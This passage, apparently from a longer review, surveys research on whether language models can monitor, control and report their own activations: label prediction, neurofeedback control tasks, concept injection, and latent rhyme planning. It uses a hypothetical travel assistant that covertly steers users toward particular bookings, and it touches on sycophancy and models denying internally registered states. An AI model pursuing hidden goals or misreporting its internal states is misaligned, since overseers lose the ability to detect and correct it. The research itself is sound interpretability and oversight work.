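Ji-An and colleagues infer that a model can monitor and control only a small part of its activation space. For each principal component, they divided a prompt's effect on the component it targeted by its average effect on all the components. A ratio above 1 means that the model moved the target more than it moved the average component. On average the ratio was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512, so they estimate that the controllable space has between 32 and 128 dimensions. The range is wide because they tested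 no components between those two numbers. They give no numerical estimate for the space a model can report on, saying only that it is much smaller than the whole. They compare this to a person who hears "hello" and knows what was said, but not how their brain distinguished it from "yellow".

Ji-An and colleagues argue that a model asked to explain itself can repeat what its training text says about such explanations, but has no such text to repeat when it predicts labels computed from its own activations. They conclude that it must be using some mechanism that monitors those activations. They define a second-order process as one that uses information from the computation doing the main task but is not needed for that task, and they take correct label prediction as proof of one. In an earlier version of the paper, however, they said they were not claiming to have found any ability beyond ordinary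 in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

### Predicting the label from the text

Most people could fill in the last label in the miniature prompt without seeing the middle column or knowing that it exists, because they would notice that the kind acts are labeled 1 and the unkind ones 0. The experimenters computed the labels from the activations, but the direction tracks something in the sentences themselves, so anyone who can read the sentences can work out the label without the activations.

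The pattern in the results fits this explanation at least as well as it fits monitoring. Morality is visible in the text, so the morality direction should be easy to learn. The early components capture the biggest differences between sentences, such as topic or length, many of which a reader could probably notice, while the late ones capture small differences that would be hard to spot. The "small subspace" that models can report might just be the part of their activation space that a reader could guess from the text.

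Singh and colleagues tested this by re-running the label-prediction task of Ji-An and colleagues on the ETHICS sentences, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They also re-examined a second label-prediction study, described below, and Lindsey's concept-injection experiment, which has a different design and different problems. They did not re-run the control tasks.

For the morality direction, they randomly shuffled the labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable" among the sentences before looking for the weights that separate the two groups. This still produces a direction, and each sentence still has a position along it, but that position is unrelated to morality. A model that could read its activations along any direction could still learn labels based on this position, but the models' accuracy dropped almost to what they would get by always giving the more common label.

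This result alone does not refute Ji-An and colleagues, who already held that models can report only some directions. A direction fitted to shuffled labels could easily be one that models can't report. But the result does show that the models cannot read every direction the examples pick out, and that their success depended on the label having a meaning.

The second test is closer to an outside-observer control. Each token starts with an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that is the same wherever the token appears. Singh and colleagues averaged the embeddings over each sentence and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum) to predict the principal-component labels from the average. The probe is a very poor observer because the average contains information about which words are in the sentence but not their order, and none of the model's layers has processed them.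 Trained on as many examples as the model had in its prompt, the probe matched or beat the model's accuracy.

So an observer with the same public evidence and much less computing power could have done as well. It is harder to say whether the models' predictions depended on the states they described. Llama might read its activations and happen to do no better than a word-counting classifier. Label prediction cannot show whether it does, because in ordinary use the text determines the activations, so a test that varies only the sentences always changes both together.

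### Labels made from a conflict of beliefs

The second study that Singh and colleagues re-examined, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), used a subtler label. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues set up conflicts between what a model had learned in training and what its prompt claimed. For instance, the prompt gives evidence that the capital of France is Rome, when the model has learned that it is Paris. They measured from the activations how strongly each answer was represented across the layers, and called this belief dominance. They then sorted the values into three groups and asked the model to predict the group from labelled examples.

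This looks more like self-knowledge than the morality task does, since no sentence states how firmly a model believes something. Singh and colleagues nevertheless trained probes on the embeddings of just two names. One probe had the subject and the false answer (France and Rome), and the other had the true answer and the false one (Paris and Rome). Neither had the rest of the prompt, or any sign that there was a conflict. These are the percentages of correct answers, where picking a group at random would be right a third of the time:

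| Predictor | Llama 3 70B: strength of the true answer | Llama 3 70B: strength of the false answer | Gemma 3 27B: strength of the true answer | Gemma 3 27B: strength of the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, from labelled examples | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Probe on the subject and the false answer | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |
| Probe on the true and the false answer | 49 | 57 | 55 | 48 |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes detect how common the names are. Models recall facts about famous places more reliably and are harder to talk out of them, so anyone who knows that Paris is famous can guess that a model's belief about it is strong.

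This comparison is less even than the one for the ETHICS sentences, because the model had 30 labelled examples in its prompt while the probes could train on up to 450. The probes therefore show that the two names contain enough information to do this well, but not that an outsider with 30 examples would find it.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had also tried to rule out surface patterns by changing the activations directly. When they added a pattern for the false answer, the model rated the false belief stronger and the true one weaker. They regard this as preliminary evidence of monitoring. It is some evidence, because the report changed with the model's internal state while the text stayed the same. Singh and colleagues reply that the model might be estimating belief strength from the two names, in which case changing its representation of one name would also change the estimate. In the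 terms of section 1, the report is grounded in an internal state, but that state may be the model's representation of Rome rather than the strength of its belief about France.

They object, as in section 1, that using an internal state is not enough to count as introspection. They compare this with programming, where every program uses the values stored in memory, but a "reflective" program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. A component that turns an activation into a label could already count as second-order under Ji-An and colleagues' definition, so part of the disagreement is over what the term should cover, which does not affect the probe results.

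### Holding the sentence fixed

Experimenters can keep the sentence the same so that it doesn't reveal the label. Aoki and colleagues built an experiment around this idea, though it tests whether a model can control its activations, not whether it can predict a label. By their definition, a model has privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, while an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot. This is stricter than the definition used by Song and colleagues, which requires only that the model be more reliable than an outsider who uses the same effort or less.

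The control tasks of Ji-An and colleagues do not meet this standard. A model that has to imitate label 1 can write about helping a stranger, and its activations will move along the morality direction because the sentence is about kindness. Aoki and colleagues call this the trivial mechanism. They think it may also affect the version where the experimenters supply the sentence. The model may have been preparing a kind sentence of its own before the experimenters' words replaced it, and that preparation could leave traces in the activations.

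In their own design, the model plays a game in which it has to maximise a score but may only repeat one given sentence. After each repetition it receives a number from 0 to 100, with no explanation of what the number measures. The number comes from a probe that estimates from the activations whether the sentence is, say, positive or negative in tone. A session lasts 50 rounds. They ran every session in three versions:

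- The score is 100 times the probe's probability that the sentence is positive.
- The score is 100 minus that number, so the model has to move its activations the other way to do well.
- The score is random.

Aoki and colleagues used four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families and about 250 fixed sentences from each of three collections, on sentiment, morality and truth. In the sentiment sessions, middle-layer activations drifted towards "positive" in all three versions, including the one with random scores. If they had run only the first version, the drift would have looked like successful control.

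They therefore compared the first two versions at the end of the session, looking at both the activations and whether the model called the sentence positive when asked. Of 120 such comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the direction that control would produce. These included 24 of the 40 comparisons that used sentiment sentences, but only 8 of the 40 that used true-or-false statements. By model, they included 19 of the 30 comparisons for Qwen3-8B and 6 of the 30 for the larger Qwen3-32B. All the effects were small, with the probe's output differing by less than half a standard deviation. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models do not have reliable control.

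That is a fair reading, but 45 out of 120, after correcting for the number of tests, is far too many to explain by chance. Something moved the activations, though not necessarily control. If the activations drift towards "positive" anyway, the first version of the game fills up with good scores and the reversed version with bad ones. A run of good scores might then make the activations more positive, much as good news would, and this effect would be strongest for sentiment, where most of the effects were.

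*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) added an outside observer, which the earlier control experiments lacked. One model writes sentences, a second model processes them, and the score is computed from the second model's activations. The writer sees the score and tries to raise or lower it over 20 turns. In some runs, the same model does both jobs. If access to its own activations helped a model, it should move its own score further than an equally capable model could.

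They used 42 scores and designed most of them to have no obvious relation to the text. Scores for ordinary sentences span roughly 100 points. Compared with sessions in which the scores were random, Gemma-4-31B moved its own score by 24 points in the requested direction and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while three other models hardly moved theirs. But the sentences Gemma and Qwen wrote moved the other models' scores by similar amounts. They had learned from the feedback which sentences score well, even when the score is computed from another model's activations. In label prediction, too, a model may therefore be able to learn a label from the text even if nobody can name it.

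Then they kept the sentence fixed, as Aoki and colleagues had done, and told ten models either to raise the score or to lower it. Comparing the two instructions cancels any drift that happens under both. After 30 turns, the difference between the scores under the two instructions was largest for Qwen3.5-27B, at 1.8 points. It was 1.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B and only 0.4 for Gemma-4-31B. For the other seven models, the difference was within 0.2 points of zero. Explaining how the score worked made no difference for the two Qwen models.

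Since these models could not choose their words, the most likely explanation is that they processed the same sentence slightly differently depending on what they were trying to do. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out a quirk of the random scores used for comparison. They leave open how the effect arises and whether it is introspection. A model could shift its activations in response to feedback without being able to report anything about them, as people can learn to lower a fear score without being able to explain how.

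### If the direction stood for a goal

None of these experiments labelled a goal. The closest they came was the set of sycophantic and sincere remarks, since a tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth could be part of what a model aims at. However, Ji-An and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.1, write the remarks. A Llama model that predicts their labels can tell flattery from sincerity in Claude's writing, but this doesn't show whether Llama itself flatters users.

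A better experiment would label an agent's own choices. Suppose researchers found a direction in the travel company's assistant that is strongly active when a conversation is heading for a train booking. They label the assistant's past replies by how active this direction was, keep only the replies that no outside reader can sort, and find that the assistant predicts the labels of new replies of this kind. They could then conclude that the assistant has some information about this part of its internal state that the company can't get from the transcripts. That would be privileged access, which none of the studies above has established for label prediction.

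It would not make train bookings the assistant's goal. Like the coin signal in section 2, the direction might only detect something that the assistant does not pursue. The researchers would still have to suppress the direction and see whether the replies change, and even then they could not yet tell whether the assistant was acting out of habit or following a plan.

The assistant also would not have reported a goal in any ordinary sense. It would have learned which replies go with a 1, without necessarily learning what the 1 means. The researchers picked the direction, computed the labels and know what they stand for. An agent left to itself gets no such labels, though its harness could be built to write the readings into its context. The agent would then learn about its own state from a measurement that the company can also read, much as the man in Song and colleagues' example learned of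 his fever from a thermometer.

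## Models that notice a concept placed in their activations

In label prediction, the text and the activations always changed together. In concept injection, researchers alter a model's activations without changing the text, then ask the model whether it notices anything. Someone who has only the transcript would have to guess whether the activations were altered. So would a second copy of the same model, because its own activations would be normal.

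### How researchers inject a concept

Lindsey starts by finding the pattern that stands for a word. He gives a Claude model the request "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He does the same with other words and subtracts their average:

v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

Here h is the list of activations and v is the pattern for bread. To inject the concept, he adds a multiple of v at the same layer while the model is working on something else:

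h′ = h + α · v

The number α sets the strength. Suppose there are only three activations instead of thousands, and "bread" gives (5, 1, 2) while the other words average (2, 1, 3). The pattern is the difference, (3, 0, −1), and injecting it with α = 2 adds (6, 0, −2).

A researcher first tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials. The researcher then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the reply.

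An active bread pattern also makes the model more likely to write "bread", and a model that had just written "bread" for no reason could work out that something was wrong. Lindsey therefore counts a reply as a hit only if it is coherent and the model claims to notice an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and names the right one. Another Claude model judges the replies. In one failed reply, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then stopped and changed its answer.

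### What Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported

With the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 scored a hit in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released Claude models claimed to detect a thought. A hit is therefore much more informative than a miss. If half the trials contain an injection, a hit makes an injection nearly certain, but any other reply only lowers its probability from 50 to 44 per cent (0.8/1.8). Lindsey warns that the ability is highly unreliable and usually fails.

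Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts best when the injection was about two thirds of the way through the network. With later injections, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without noticing anything odd. Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. The model tended to miss weaker injections, and stronger ones overwhelmed it. With "vegetables" injected too strongly, for example, it replied that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes the concept influenced a denial, as when the model said it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The model was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

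The injection might make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it did not answer yes more often. The model might also claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. To test this, Lindsey told the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

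The explanation at the start matters a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 replies showed any sign of recognising the concept. The replies also contain claims he cannot check, such as that a thought feels "overly intense". The experiment supports only the model's detection and naming of the concept, and the model may have made up the rest.

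### A model that detects the concept and denies it

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran a stricter version on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model anyone can download. They injected the concept only while the model processed the first exchange, which they had scripted, and stopped before asking about the injection. The model could then detect the injection only by using attention to retrieve information from the altered activations at earlier tokens. They started the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

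With a plain description of the experiment, that probability was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. They then added a document that explained how a language model could access its earlier activations and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one, so detection rose by almost 40 percentage points and false positives by only 0.6 points.

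A researcher who sampled answers without the document would see about one "yes" in 330 injected trials, and would probably conclude that the model doesn't notice the injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected the concept at layers 21 to 42 of 64. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer's activations, as if the model had to answer there. The probability of "yes" began to differ between injected and normal runs around layer 48. The gap was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability came close to 100 per cent after an injection. That probability dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

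They suggest three possible reasons for the drop but tested none of them. Training on human feedback may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities. Its pretraining text may describe few AI systems that can detect such things, making "yes" an unlikely continuation. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to "no". The last layers also help compute the answer, so a "yes" at layer 60 is not necessarily a conclusion that the model reached and then hid.

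The effects of different prompts suggest that the model does not understand what was done to it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues averaged its accuracy on injected and normal trials, so that guessing would score 50 per cent. The model scored 70 per cent with the document, and 84 per cent when they kept the document but falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned it towards a concept. It did equally well when they asked vaguely whether any concept seemed salient and padded the prompt with filler. The document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 75 to 38 per cent.

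### What happens between the injection and the answer

In each layer of a language model, attention is followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token's activations separately. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced detection in Google's Gemma 3 27B mainly to the feed-forward networks. They used a separately trained tool to break the networks' computation into features, each of which responds to a fairly specific pattern.

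Some of these features, called gates, push the model towards answering "No" and are typically most active when nobody has injected anything. Other features, called evidence carriers, are most common just after the injection layer, and each responds to certain kinds of disturbance. For instance, some that respond to an injection of "granite" normally respond to geological terms. Together, the hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers reduce the gates' activity, and once it is low enough, the model can answer "Yes".

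Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the gates directly. When they reset the gates to their normal values but left the concept in place, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' values from an injected run into a normal one, the model reported detecting a thought in up to 25.1 per cent of trials, although no concept had been injected. The model's reports therefore depend on the gates, and a researcher can produce false ones by adjusting them.

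The ability to notice an injected concept seems to come from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not one had been injected. Macar and colleagues also tested the versions of OLMo published after each stage of its training. OLMo first distinguished injected trials from normal ones after a stage in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Such training apparently teaches a model to answer "no" consistently by default, and an injection can then change that answer.

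Feedback training may also make a model too ready to deny that a concept was injected. When Macar and colleagues removed an internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection of a weaker injection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. This fits the idea that feedback training makes Qwen deny what its middle layers register, though nobody has shown that the same features are involved in Qwen.

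Their results also bear on the suspicion that injection merely makes a model more likely to say yes. They cite Victor Godet, who found that injection made Mistral-22B more likely to answer yes when asked about injected thoughts, but had about the same effect on questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. If Gemma detected concepts only because some activation patterns made it more likely to say yes, then adding the difference between two concepts might trigger detection, but subtracting it would have the opposite effect. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily, adding and subtracting the difference both triggered detection in 23.3 per cent of cases.

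*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* tests whether models can locate an injected concept, instead of asking them yes-or-no questions. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten labelled words in the prompt, or nowhere, and the model had to give the label or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not rely on text it had already written. Three models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, found the right word in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten. Injecting random patterns of the same size gave results below chance. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. The Llama model also raised many false alarms with some sets of labels.

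The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible (a head is one of the units that carry out attention in each layer). In each model, 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any word, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which word it reported. In one test, the researchers set the middle heads' outputs to what they were during an injection at one word, and the later heads' outputs to what they were during an injection at another. The models named the later heads' word in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the middle heads' word in 3 to 5 per cent.

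Macar and colleagues had found no single attention head that mattered much in Gemma. The two accounts are compatible, because the ten-word task requires attention to carry information from the altered word to the end of the prompt. The ten-word study also helps explain why models miss so many concepts. The concepts that models located well caused only slightly larger disturbances than the others, but the middle heads were better aligned to detect them.

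### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

Models may be able to detect that something has been injected into their activations without being able to tell what it is. Lindsey found that random patterns, if he made them strong enough, led Opus 4.1 to report an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. Subtracting a concept's pattern worked about as well as adding it. The model said it noticed "mirror", "water" or "Pennsylvania", which had no discernible connection to what he had done.

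Macar and colleagues found that detecting a concept and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms. To measure naming, they began the model's answer with a sentence saying that it had detected a thought. Resetting the gates, which had cut detection by about three quarters, lowered naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. They also cite Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who found that models often notice that something is wrong and then make up what it is. Naming is less surprising than detection, since a bread pattern pushes the model towards the word "bread" anyway.

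Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried to separate naming the concept from this push to say its word. They injected one of nine concepts, stopped the injection and asked the model to pick the concept's number from a freshly shuffled list, so that a push to say the word could not by itself produce the right answer. With the best prompt, a reading near the end of the network identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but never "cats" or "bread". The researchers concede that this shows only that the injected pattern persisted and influenced the choice, and that the model may not have recognised it as its own thought.

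*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* gives a different reply, that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. That seems right for the bare claim that something has changed. But Singh and colleagues found that models showing the effect cannot reliably tell a change to their activations from a matched change to their input, so even "something has changed inside me" may be more specific than what the model detected.

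### Reporting states that arise naturally

Lindsey acknowledges that models never encounter concept injection in ordinary use, and wonders why training would produce a mechanism that detects it. He supposes that the mechanism developed for another purpose. One of his experiments tests a more natural case, in which models judge whether they meant to say a word that someone else had put in their reply. Still, a model that notices an injected pattern may be unable to report anything about its normal workings.

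In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report on their own internal workings. Proprioception is the sense that tells people where their limbs are without looking. His main example comes from mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts to process it. Geiping asked questions such as which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". With 256 experts per layer, a random guess would be right once in 256 tries on average, and anyone with full access to the computation can check the answer. He also asked which next word the model had ranked third most likely, how uncertain its prediction had been, and at which layer the prediction had settled.

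A model that has not been trained on such questions cannot answer them, because its earlier training never showed it the answers. Every training step changes the network and can change which expert it picks, so Geiping recorded the right answer during the same computation in which the model learned from it. In experiments mainly with a small model of 8 billion parameters, the models learned to answer most types of question. They could also answer questions about parts of a conversation that the training had not covered. They did not learn to report what share of the total weight the router had given to the leading expert.

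A model might learn that "cat" usually goes to expert 31 and say so without consulting its internal state, and an outside observer could learn this too. To discourage this, Geiping gave much less weight in training to answers that a simple table matching words to experts would get right. A more direct test uses cases where two experts are nearly tied. Tiny rounding differences can then decide which expert the router picks, and these can change depending on whether the computer processes the text alone or with other texts. The models named one of the two tied experts, but they could only guess which one the router had picked.

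By Geiping's definition, a report should change when the state changes naturally, even if the text stays the same. The models' reports did not reliably do this in near-ties. When he changed the routing by hand, models trained on their own conversations did better than chance, except when he replaced the top expert with a random one. Their reports therefore seem to depend partly on the state they describe, but not closely enough to be reliable in near-ties.

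Geiping does not call this introspection, because the choice of expert exists whether or not the model reports it and others can verify it, whereas human introspection has no sense organ of its own and nobody else can check its reports. Under the definition in section 1, an accurate report that depends on the routing would still count as introspection. Being able to check the reports still matters for goals, because Geiping had to compute the right answers to train his models. Researchers would likewise have to know a model's goal before they could train it in the same way to report that goal.

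### Which representations a model can put into words

A model may also have internal states that it cannot report at all. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied which of its representations Claude can put into words. They developed a method called the Jacobian lens, which Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains. (A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output of a function responds to a small change in each input.) The reportable representations form what they call the J-space. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) locate this space in a band of intermediate layers.

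Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes its title from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The paper distinguishes brain activity that people can describe, control and reason with from the rest, such as the activity that adjusts posture. Claude's J-space appears to have a similar role to the first kind. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

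In one of Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 had some control over such a representation. When he told it to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, the aquarium pattern was stronger than when he told it not to think about them.

If a model's reports draw mainly on the J-space, it may be able to describe only some of the causes of its behaviour. For example, if the travel company's assistant compares routes in the J-space by whether they end in a train booking, it could perhaps describe that comparison. But a habit of adding a timetable whenever someone mentions a trip might work entirely outside the J-space, as fluent grammar does. The assistant would then have no internal record to report if someone asked why it added the timetable, though it could still give a plausible reason.

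### From a detected concept to a goal

Suppose researchers inject the pattern for "train" into the assistant, and it correctly reports a thought about trains before it has written anything about them. This would show that the assistant can sometimes detect a concept in its activations without inferring it from its own writing. But it wouldn't establish that the assistant wants people to take the train, because the same pattern could be active when a user has just mentioned a train or when the company has told the assistant to avoid the topic. The coin signal in section 2 had the same limitation.

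If models detect injections as departures from normal activity, this mechanism would miss a goal that the assistant has had since training, because that goal would influence every conversation and so be part of its normal activity. The assistant could then notice a goal that researchers had just added without noticing one it had from training.

To test whether a model knows its goals, researchers would need to inject something other than a word. Lindsey suggests trying propositions, behavioural tendencies and preferences. Researchers could look for a pattern that makes the assistant steer users towards coaches instead of trains, even by indirect means. They could inject this pattern and, before the assistant makes any suggestion, ask what it is trying to achieve. If it said "coach bookings" only when the pattern also changed its choices, and not when they injected only the concept of a coach,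 its report would depend on what it was aiming at.

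## Models that plan ahead, and whether they can tell

An assistant can correctly report a goal only if it has one. If all its suggestions come from habit, "I am trying to get coach bookings" is false, even if the assistant is good at detecting concepts in its activations. The detour in section 2 could show from the outside that an assistant is planning, but a transcript often can't, so researchers have looked for plans inside language models. Their best-known example involves a rhyme.

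### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to the summary in *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the model's activations already contained a pattern for "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that pattern, the model ended the line much more often with another rhyme, such as "habit". When they injected the pattern for "green", which doesn't rhyme, the model ended the line with "green".

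The words before the rhyme changed too. Without the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". So the model had chosen "like a starving" to prepare for an animal, rather than improvising until the last word and then picking one that rhymed. Ending on "rabbit" is therefore a goal in the stronger sense of section 1, though a very small one. It is less clear that the model is a planner. It used another rhyme when "rabbit" was unavailable, but it may not have compared the two outcomes, as a planner would.

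Maar and colleagues also point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect to replicate the work. In 2026, three groups published tests on models that anyone can download.

### When planning appears

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning that happens only in a model's activations. The model must have a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, which the paper calls forward planning. The same representation must also cause it to write something that leads up to the word, which is called backward planning. Predicting the word from the activations isn't enough. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict many steps ahead, but it has nothing to plan. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin",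 but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

One simple test of planning is the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an accountant", and it needs some idea of the noun to get the article right. Among five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always wrote "a". Accuracy improved with size, but only the largest model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. The smaller models often computed the answer but didn't use it in time to choose the word before it. In a similar task about dogs leaving, they could compute how many remained and still write "there are 1 dog".

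Hanna and Ameisen then used a separate tool to find features that represented the noun while the model was choosing the article. Setting these features to zero in cases the model had got right made it less likely to write "an". Multiplying them by five in cases it had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect before nouns that take "a". The models write "a" by default, so they need the plan only to write "an". Someone who reads "a lawyer" in a transcript therefore cannot tell whether the model planned the noun.

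A feature for "accountant" might favour "an" because the two words often go together, without any planning. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the feature while holding the model's other features fixed, so that only its direct effect on the next word remained. That effect was much weaker, which suggests that the feature normally works through intermediate features that favour one article. Another possibility is that the model stores "an accountant" as a single unit, but they consider that much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they also found planning.

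Longer plans were rare. The same models completed 985 couplets from their first lines, and the largest found a true rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. It usually did so with little foresight, writing most of the second line without working towards a particular rhyme. Then features that respond to the approaching end of a line made it attend to the end of the first line and pick up the sound to match.

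Hanna and Ameisen also changed the rhyme directly by weakening the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthening those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new sound about 40 per cent of the time, so they were planning forward. The other words in the second line changed as well, but not in a way that prepared for the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word and asked the model to complete the line again while still pushing it towards the new sound. It was no more likely to reach that sound from the new line than from the original one.

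Hanna and Ameisen did find some short plans. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for "night" that was active a few words before it wrote "in the night". When they activated such features while the models continued children's stories, the models often wrote a whole phrase that suited the word, and the larger models did so more often. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan backwards. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own output has to continue from whatever it wrote, even if it prepared badly, so it may be under more pressure to plan.

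Maar and colleagues conclude that planning of this kind is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they averaged the activations over 85 lines ending in each sound and took the difference. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token at the end of a new first line. After a line ending in "bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they changed the activations to favor the rhyme sound in "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

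To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the last word again. Every model produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance. The subject matter could explain some of this, since a couplet that begins with night may well mention light without any plan. The steering results are less open to this objection because the first line stays the same. Still, beating chance is a weaker test than Hanna and Ameisen's, which required the new line to make the new rhyme easier to reach.

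### Information that a model has but does not use

The position of the intervention matters too. Maar and colleagues intervened at either the line break or the last word of the first line, and used whichever worked better. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports that the last word worked better in most of their models. The model has already read that word, and changing its activations can have much the same effect as changing the word itself. An effect there shows that the model uses the first line to find a rhyme, as any rhyming model must, but not that it has chosen a rhyme before it starts writing.

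Ma and Rui compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better there than at the next token. In ordinary prose, similar probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guesses based on word frequencies.

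They then tested whether the models use this information. They took a first line ending in, say, "fright", and replaced the activations at one position with those from a version ending in "fear". If the model uses the information at that position, it should now rhyme with "fear". These are the percentages of couplets that took the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at every layer:

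| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. Changing the last word worked in the early layers but mostly stopped around layer 30 of 62. Changing the line break began to work at about that depth, and its success rate peaked at 63 per cent when Ma and Rui changed a single layer. They traced the transfer to five attention heads, which copy information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Changing only that route redirected 57 per cent of couplets. These rates come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 couplets for each, and the peak varied from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs. Ma and Rui do not know why Gemma differs, and they did not test whether it then prepares the rest of the line.

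The other large models have the rhyme information at the line break but hardly use it there. They go back to the last word when they need it. A researcher who had only the probe would wrongly conclude that Qwen3 32B chooses its rhyme before it starts the line. The model could make the same mistake about itself. Even if it could read its activations at the line break and correctly report a rhyme there, the report would not describe anything that guides its writing.

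### Accepting a word as intended

These experiments test whether models plan. A model that plans may still be unable to report a particular plan, such as "I was going to end on rabbit". Even if it can, it may not know that it plans in general, in the sense of being able to predict that it will choose its words to suit what comes later. In the rhyme experiments, researchers changed the models' plans but didn't ask the models about them.

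Lindsey came closer to testing reports of a particular plan. He showed a Claude model a sentence and asked it for the first word that came to mind, but he wrote the model's answer himself, using a random word such as "bread" (a technique called prefilling). In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models typically called it an accident, which was correct.

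A model could work this out by rereading the conversation and judging, as any reader could, that "bread" is an unlikely response to the sentence. Or it could use attention to check what it had been about to say. To find out which, Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the prefilled word. The model then tended to accept the word as intended, even though the transcript was unchanged and an outside observer reading it would still call the word an accident.

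He ran this on 50 random pairs of sentence and word, with several controls:

- Injecting the concept only after the prefilled word, while the model read the question about it, did not have a similar effect. The pattern had to be there before the word appeared.
- He compared the results with trials that had no injection and trials that had a random concept, and measured the effect against whichever had fewer denials.
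- He checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the injection had simply made it misread the text.

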